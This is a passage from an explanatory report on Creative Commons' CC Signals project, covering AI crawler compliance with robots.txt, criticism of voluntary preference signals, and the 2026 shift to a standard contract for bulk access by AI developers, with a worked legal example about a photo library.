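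The crawlers that collect training data departed from this pattern, with compliance highest under the full ban, at 77%. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied fully, while Bytespider, whose owner ByteDance does not promise to respect robots.txt, scored 3%. Crawlers for AI search did worse as a group, at 35%. PerplexityBot scored 20%, and Applebot scored 4% even though Apple promises to respect the file. These figures come from one site and rely on the name each bot gives, so impostors may be responsible for some of the violations. The figures also exclude scrapers that give no name.

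*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) supports this, citing an earlier test in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, respected the file. By contrast, *terms.txt* (2026) cites an August 2025 report by the internet company Cloudflare, which caught Perplexity using undeclared bot names and rotating between networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler. So the precedent holds for only some of the largest developers.

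Even the good results probably overstate how well CC Signals would work. A crawler can easily obey a ban by skipping a page, and the website can check its logs to see whether it did. A developer that honors Credit + Direct Contribution has to pay, and the steward can't see what went into the model or whether the valuation was fair. A signal also comes too late for copies that already exist. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset built from Common Crawl's archive, which leaves out sites that ban its crawler, and still found that crawler named in some 353,000 robots.txt files. The owners probably changed their minds after the archive had copied their pages.

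The second precedent was the CC licenses themselves. Creative Commons argued that they work because people choose to follow them, and that lawsuits over them are rare. But it conceded that the licenses also "carry the weight of copyright infringement risk". Lawsuits may be rare because people share the norm of following the licenses or because they fear being sued, and the small number of cases doesn't show which. The difference matters for signals, because a signal without copyright behind it would rely on the norm alone.

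Its last argument was that developers who ignore creators' wishes will hurt themselves, because people will stop publishing openly and models will become less accurate and less up to date. There is good evidence that sites are restricting AI crawlers. *terms.txt* reports that in the year to April 2024, the share of text covered by robots.txt restrictions on these crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5% in the training collections studied, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites.

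The web as a whole has restricted AI training much less. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026 and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% opted out of AI training. Those figures are probably underestimates, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.3% opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list. Popular sites opted out 4 to 13 times as often as the rest. The paper also cites a finding that 60% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

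Developers are therefore losing some of the material they should most want, which supports the argument from self-interest. But every developer benefits if the web stays open, including those that ignore the signals, while the burden of honoring a signal falls on the developer that honors it. Creative Commons wanted stewards to act together because a single preference is "inconsequential in the machine age". One company honoring the signals would also make little difference, but the proposal had no mechanism for getting developers to act together.

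Lawenda's study also found that 60% to 95% of a web platform's sites carry an opt-out when the platform sets it by default, but at most 2.1% do when owners have to switch it on. Without a platform's help, CC Signals would probably have stayed rare outside institutions that sought them out. If a platform did turn them on for every site, a developer could fairly question whether the signals expressed the site owners' preferences or the platform's.

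### Objections that the signals were too weak

More than 800 people attended the launch webinar, according to the opening post of *Chime on your thoughts on CC Signals*, a thread on an open education forum. Hundreds sent comments over the summer. Creative Commons first replied on July 2 and published a fuller summary, *We Asked, You Answered*, on August 27.

Many people asked why there was no opt-out. Creative Commons' *Why CC Signals* (2025), the July reply, said that creators who want to refuse all machine use don't need a CC signal, because the IETF standard already lets them do so. That is technically right, since the museum could delete everything after the `n` to leave a plain refusal. But the answer did little for artists who wanted Creative Commons to back their refusal, especially since "Don't train" had been the first of the organization's own examples a year earlier.

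Others objected that developers could ignore the signals. According to the summary, they pointed to evidence that AI companies already ignore copyright, licenses and robots.txt. Doug Belshaw, a Creative Commons fellow, called the framework "little more than a polite request" in *Is CC Signals the new robots.txt?*. He argued that those with the most to gain from ignoring signals are the least likely to pay attention to them. Creative Commons had said in July that it designed the signals to express expectations even where copyright does not apply. In August it promised clearer messages, work on specific uses, and trials with pilot adopters, but no means of enforcement. Anderson later noticed that Creative Commons still described the signals as criteria developers "must meet", when they were only requests.

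A third group thought the proposal favored AI companies because it made training look legitimate but did little to protect creators. Creative Commons replied that its motive was to defend the commons and promised to explain its principles better. It had already written in July that the companies' current practices "pose a threat to the future of the commons". But critics had some grounds for suspicion, because none of the four signals let a steward reserve its material for noncommercial AI, an option that three of the six CC licenses offer for other uses.

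Creative Commons conceded the most to individual creators, who found little in the proposal for them. In its August summary, it admitted that the tool was "designed to serve large and open dataset holders, not the individual creator". It blamed the confusion partly on its choice of technology, since anyone with a website can use robots.txt. But in July it had presented the signals as a way for "creators who want to share their work" to express their concerns, so it had caused some of the confusion itself. The full report behind the proposal, which Radny quotes, had called an individual work "infinitesimally small" in the context of machine reuse. That is a fair reason for starting with stewards, but starting there offers nothing to an illustrator with a portfolio site. Creative Commons promised to concentrate on specific uses. It missed its November 2025 date for a first test version, and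 by 2026 it was redesigning the project around an enforceable contract.

### Objections that the signals betrayed open sharing

Stephen Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on online learning, objected on the day of the launch that the proposal turns sharing into a transaction, in which you may use the content "only if you 'give back'". In his view, it lets people pretend that some law forbids AI use and then grant exceptions. He proposed two further codes, one for noncommercial use and, as a joke, `cc-payMEpayME`. In a later post, he said that he is happy for anyone, including companies, to use his work, and that he chooses NonCommercial licenses only to stop others from charging for it.

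Belshaw shared the worry about transactions. In the forum thread, he added that people adopted CC licenses because they were useful even if no one else did, while the signals depend on everyone agreeing. Another participant called the project "a reversal for Creative Commons". Anderson asked whether it is in the spirit of openness for a creator to define responsible use for everyone else. Flynn had raised a similar question about new restrictions in 2023.

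Creative Commons answered that unconditional sharing is already in decline, as people who feel exploited put up paywalls or stop publishing. It wanted "a path between a free-for-all and an internet of paywalls". It also insisted that Direct Contribution was not a commercial transaction and that knowledge should not be a commodity. How far this answers Downes depends on the signal. Credit adds little to what CC BY has always required, and Credit + Open resembles ShareAlike, which open-sharing advocates have long accepted. Direct Contribution is harder to defend, because a request for money in proportion to use looks like a price, even if the developer sets the amount.

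Some people were more sympathetic. One forum participant thought the plan would be difficult but was an essential start. Radny, who works at a Swiss research library, found "a lot of idealism and wishful thinking" in it, and added that the commons had started that way too.

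## The 2026 change from voluntary signals to a contract for bulk access

### Pay-to-crawl and the RSL standard

While Creative Commons was reworking its signals, other groups were building pay-to-crawl systems, which automatically charge machines for access to a website. A crawler identifies its operator, often with a cryptographic key. The website's rules then determine whether the operator gets free access, has to pay or is blocked. If the operator pays, the system delivers the pages and logs what the crawler took. Creative Commons' *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025) lists Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl and a service called TollBit among its examples.

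Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an open standard for publishing such terms in machine-readable form. Its sponsor, the RSL Collective, launched it in September 2025 and released version 1.0 on December 10. A publisher can demand payment for each crawl or for each use of its content in an answer, or can ask only for credit and a working link. The RSL Collective's example of the credit-only option points to the CC BY license.

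Creative Commons worked with the collective to add another option, called contribution. Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* defines this as a "good faith monetary or in-kind contribution" that supports the content or the wider ecosystem around it. It combines what the 2025 proposal had split into two signals. Creative Commons again insisted that giving back is different from paying a fee, but that distinction is hard to maintain if a publisher can refuse access until a company gives more.

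Two days later, Creative Commons' *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl* gave these systems qualified support. They might help independent websites pay for heavy machine traffic and stay public instead of putting up paywalls. But Creative Commons feared that rightsholders would use them to make excessive profits without passing anything on to the original creators, and that the companies running them would become gatekeepers that monitor how people use content. It also worried that crude blocking would shut out researchers, archives and teachers.

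It proposed seven principles in response. Web hosts should not turn on pay-to-crawl for customers by default. Websites should be able to treat a researcher differently from an AI company, and to slow heavy traffic instead of blocking it. Pay-to-crawl systems should use open standards, collect only the data they need for billing, and allow payments to groups of creators. They should also preserve public-interest access and copyright exceptions, so that a lawful use does not become illegal just because the user ignored the website's payment terms.

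That last demand limits what a website can achieve by posting terms, because a company whose training is fair use would not break the law by declining to pay. In the same month, however, Creative Commons announced a pilot with Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, to test ways of giving CC Signals "some measure of legal enforceability".

### The April 2026 reversal

In its *Update on CC Signals* of April 23, 2026, Creative Commons conceded its critics' main point from the previous summer, that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power". It had assumed that norms would move AI developers in a better direction.

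Creative Commons did not add enforcement through a new version of the CC licenses, although it had updated them before. It gave two reasons: the licenses deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, and they don't allow extra restrictions on uses outside that scope. Under its trademark policy, a work can no longer be presented as CC-licensed if someone attaches terms that reduce the license's permissions. If the licenses had an AI clause reaching beyond copyright, people could no longer rely on them without checking for extra conditions.

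The other reason was disagreement among the people who use the licenses. Some in the open movement think any attempt to control AI uses that copyright doesn't cover is a betrayal, while others think it is essential. Creative Commons thought these views might be impossible to reconcile. With a separate tool, people who want conditions can have them without changing the licenses for everyone else.

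### The May 2026 plan

Creative Commons set out its plan on May 13. It argued that creators and institutions were already restricting access in ways that harmed people they did not mean to exclude. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large scholarly publisher, had begun recommending CC BY-NC-ND, which hinders human collaboration. News sites that block bots also block archives, and X's paid API keeps out researchers.

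The plan had four parts. The first, guidance on the existing licenses, appeared in September. The second would make attribution a requirement instead of a preference, starting with retrieval-augmented generation. The third would support opt-outs that don't restrict public-interest uses, and the fourth was a legal tool to let stewards set conditions for access to whole collections. Heavy bulk users might face more conditions, and public-interest uses would face none. Creative Commons set out to raise $5 million for the work.

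The opt-out proposals went to the IETF, the standards body whose draft vocabulary CC Signals had built on. Keller and Thomson (2025), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, let a website allow or disallow two uses of its content, training foundation models and search. They provide no enforcement, and they accept that someone may ignore a preference for reasons such as research, preservation or accessibility. Zehta (2026), in *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions*, wrote Creative Commons' proposal to turn that discretion into a fixed list. Whatever preference a website stated, it would not apply to:

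- detecting malicious content
- translation and accessibility tools for end users
- public archiving by organizations that preserve the stated preferences
- analysis and research by heritage institutions and by nonprofit research or educational organizations

The list would matter most where a preference has legal force, as it may in the EU. Research organizations and heritage institutions there already have an exception, but a company that makes captioning software does not. If the standard excludes captioning from the preference, the company can argue that the website never reserved that use.

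Zehta's April 2026 version was an individual draft, meaning the IETF working group had not adopted it, and it was due to expire on October 24 unless he renewed it. The vocabulary was also unfinished. Thomson (2026) edited a further version of it, dated April 28 and due to expire on October 30, and the group aimed to submit a final text in August.

The vocabulary also no longer matched the 2025 signals. Under the December 2025 version, software must ignore any label or parameter that the standard doesn't define. The museum in the earlier example used the label `train-genai`, which that version doesn't define, so a crawler following the standard would find no preference. If the museum switched to the new label, `train-ai`, the crawler would read the refusal but ignore the exception that followed it.

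Creative Commons took the plan for enforceable tools to a workshop of legal, policy and technical experts in London. *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* reports broad support with some dissent, and a warning that new tools could go too far in meeting creators' demands and leave the commons worse off. Even supporters disagreed about how the tools should work. Creative Commons responded by narrowing the project to one tool and a small group of stewards who would test it. Research libraries were interested but not yet convinced. LIBER, the European association of research libraries, arranged a meeting in June on whether CC Signals could address their concerns about access to scholarly work and control over it.

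### The contract and the costs behind it

By November 2026 the tool was a standard contract for bulk access, meaning access to a large part of a collection at once. In *Advancing CC Signals*, Harris (2026) explains that the contract would be between an AI developer and an organization that offers its collection as a dataset download or through an API, which lets software request records directly. Creative Commons is starting with stewards of CC-licensed and public domain material, but any organization that provides bulk access could use the contract, whatever the copyright status of its content.

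On November 2 and 3, Creative Commons met possible early adopters in Chicago, including the Wikimedia Foundation, the news site The Conversation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, MIT Open Learning, the Munch Museum and Civic News Company. Harris describes the organizations as exploring adoption and names no AI developer among them. A public test version, or alpha, is planned for early 2027.

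Hollich says Creative Commons is still working on the conditions for developers. She also describes a second branch of CC Signals, which covers norms and best practices. In November, Creative Commons still promised "a spectrum of preferences" on its project page, so a visitor could easily miss that the first tool is a contract.

Harris argues that large-scale automated access, mostly by commercial AI developers, places unsustainable demands on stewards. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download images and video from its projects had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting openly licensed images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. The shares differ because the foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers, while crawlers also fetch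 obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centers at greater cost.

These figures come from one unusually large steward, and the 65% covers all bots, not only those of AI companies. Still, they show a cost unrelated to copyright. A crawler burdens the servers as much when it collects public domain scans as when it collects protected photographs. An API can deliver the same material far more cheaply, but it saves money only if developers use it instead of crawling.

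### Attribution and SourceConnection

Credit is an obvious condition for such a contract, but Creative Commons had to rethink what it could ask for. Its *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains why developers generally can't trace an answer to particular training sources. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the model does not access the texts afterward. The same information may also appear in many places in the training data, which makes it hard to tell which copy influenced an answer.

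Researchers are trying to estimate that influence. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* describes a method called influence functions, which estimates how much an answer would change if one source had been missing from the training data. Doing this exactly requires a table relating every parameter to every other one. For a model with 3 trillion parameters, that table would have 9 × 10²⁴ entries, too many to store. Approximations that need less computation can be fairly accurate for small models but quickly become unreliable as models grow, and different methods often give different results for the same source. Even a reliable method might only identify a file with no author's name attached.

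The sources of a RAG system's answer are easier to trace because the system fetches documents when the user asks a question. It can split each document into passages, give each passage an ID, and attach the relevant ID to a claim in the answer as a link. The link shows that the page supports the claim, but the claim may still have come from the model's training. Systems often omit links they could provide. Creative Commons cites research led by the AI Disclosures Project, which found no attribution in more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models.

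In May, Creative Commons called missing attribution "a consequence of choices made during design, not a technical inevitability". By November, Harris accepted that it generally isn't possible to trace a current model's response to a training source. Both statements can be true because developers could have kept better records from the start, but a contract offered in 2027 has to work with existing models.

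Harris introduces the term SourceConnection in answer to this problem. Hollich describes it as building on attribution as a form of reciprocity, with the aim of making "connections to sources more transparent". The idea appears to be that a developer should disclose its connection to a source even when nobody can match a particular work to a particular answer. So far this is an aim that a court could not enforce. In March Creative Commons had listed some things developers can already do, such as citing a training dataset or the web domains they crawled. A duty to disclose sources would suit a contract with a steward, because the steward's collection is easy to name, but it would do little for an individual photographer whose picture is one of a million in the collection.

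### One library and three developers

Suppose a library has digitized a million photographs. Some are in the public domain, and others are under CC BY, with the photographers holding the copyright. Anyone can view them on the library's website. The library also offers the whole collection through an API to AI developers that sign a contract. In this example, the contract requires them to name the library as a source and help pay for its servers.

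If the first developer signs the contract and then trains a model without naming the library or paying, the library can sue for breach of contract. The library doesn't have to own the copyright or prove infringement, and the developer can't rely on fair use, which is a defense only to infringement. Creative Commons gains this advantage by moving beyond copyright. The library can also cut off the developer's access, which may be quicker than a lawsuit.

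The second developer ignores the API and scrapes the public website. It has signed nothing, so the contract doesn't bind it. The library could put similar terms on its website, but it would have to show that the developer had agreed to them, and it might still lose. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social media company X sued a business that scraped public posts and sold the data, which X's terms prohibited. William Alsup, the federal judge who later ruled on Anthropic's training, dismissed the suit. X did not own the copyright in its users' posts, and he held that federal copyright law overrode its attempt to use state contract law to control who copied them. Otherwise, he reasoned, X could have created a private copyright system with no room for fair use.

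This reasoning threatens even the claim against the first developer, because X had argued that Bright Data accepted its terms. Like X, the library holds other people's works. But Alsup treated X's claims about access to its servers separately from its claims about copying, and rejected the access claims because X had not adequately alleged that the scraping harmed its systems. A library that charges for a service it provides, and can document what heavy use costs, has a better argument than one that tries to control what a developer does with the photographs.

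Other American courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that came with a CD-ROM of telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract affects only the parties to it, while a copyright binds everyone. The ruling helps the library against the first developer, but its reasoning also shows why the contract cannot bind the third.

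The third developer has no agreement with the library and gets the files from someone who downloaded them earlier. If the files came from the first developer, the library might sue that company for passing them on, but only if the contract prohibited it. The library could include such a clause for the public domain photographs. The CC BY photographs are harder, because CC BY lets everyone who receives a work share it again and forbids anyone who passes it on from adding terms that restrict this. The library relies on the photographers' license to supply the files, so it could breach CC BY by banning further sharing, and the photographers could then object.

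The same problem could affect other terms. A rule that the developer may train only open models on the pictures probably restricts what CC BY allows, though a fee for using the API probably doesn't, because the license gives nobody a right to free delivery. The photographers could agree to separate terms, since they own the rights, but a collection may have thousands of contributors, many of them impossible to find. Hollich lists preserving open licenses among the aims of the contract. If Creative Commons holds to that aim, the contract can set terms for how CC-licensed works are delivered much more freely than for how they are used.

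### Conditional access or enclosure

Creative Commons argues that these limits are worth accepting because "conditional access is better than no access". A steward that can't afford the traffic may otherwise block all machines, as some news sites have, which shuts out archives and researchers along with AI companies. A contract can distinguish between these groups and leave the public website unchanged for human readers.

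The objection is that the contract encloses the commons by putting conditions on knowledge that people had made free for everyone. Public domain works are the hardest case because nobody holds a copyright in them to license. The conditions might also favor the largest AI companies, which can easily pay and hire lawyers, over startups and volunteer projects. Tumadóttir took the objection seriously, asking in September how boundaries around shared knowledge would differ from "enclosure or monopolistic value capture".

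If anyone can still copy the photographs from the library's website, the contract encloses very little, but developers have little reason to sign it except to get a faster and more complete supply. The library could give them a stronger reason by slowing or blocking scrapers, but that would bring the contract closer to the enclosure Creative Commons wants to avoid. Slowing traffic in proportion to its cost seems easier to defend than blocking it, because anyone willing to wait can still collect the files.

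The promised exemption for public-interest uses would address part of the objection, but it depends on telling those uses apart from commercial ones. LAION, a nonprofit, made the dataset that Stability AI used to train its image generator. A similar group could request the library's full collection free of charge and publish it as a research dataset, which any company could then use for training. To prevent this, the library would have to forbid the group to share the files, but CC BY does not let it do that for the photographs it doesn't own.
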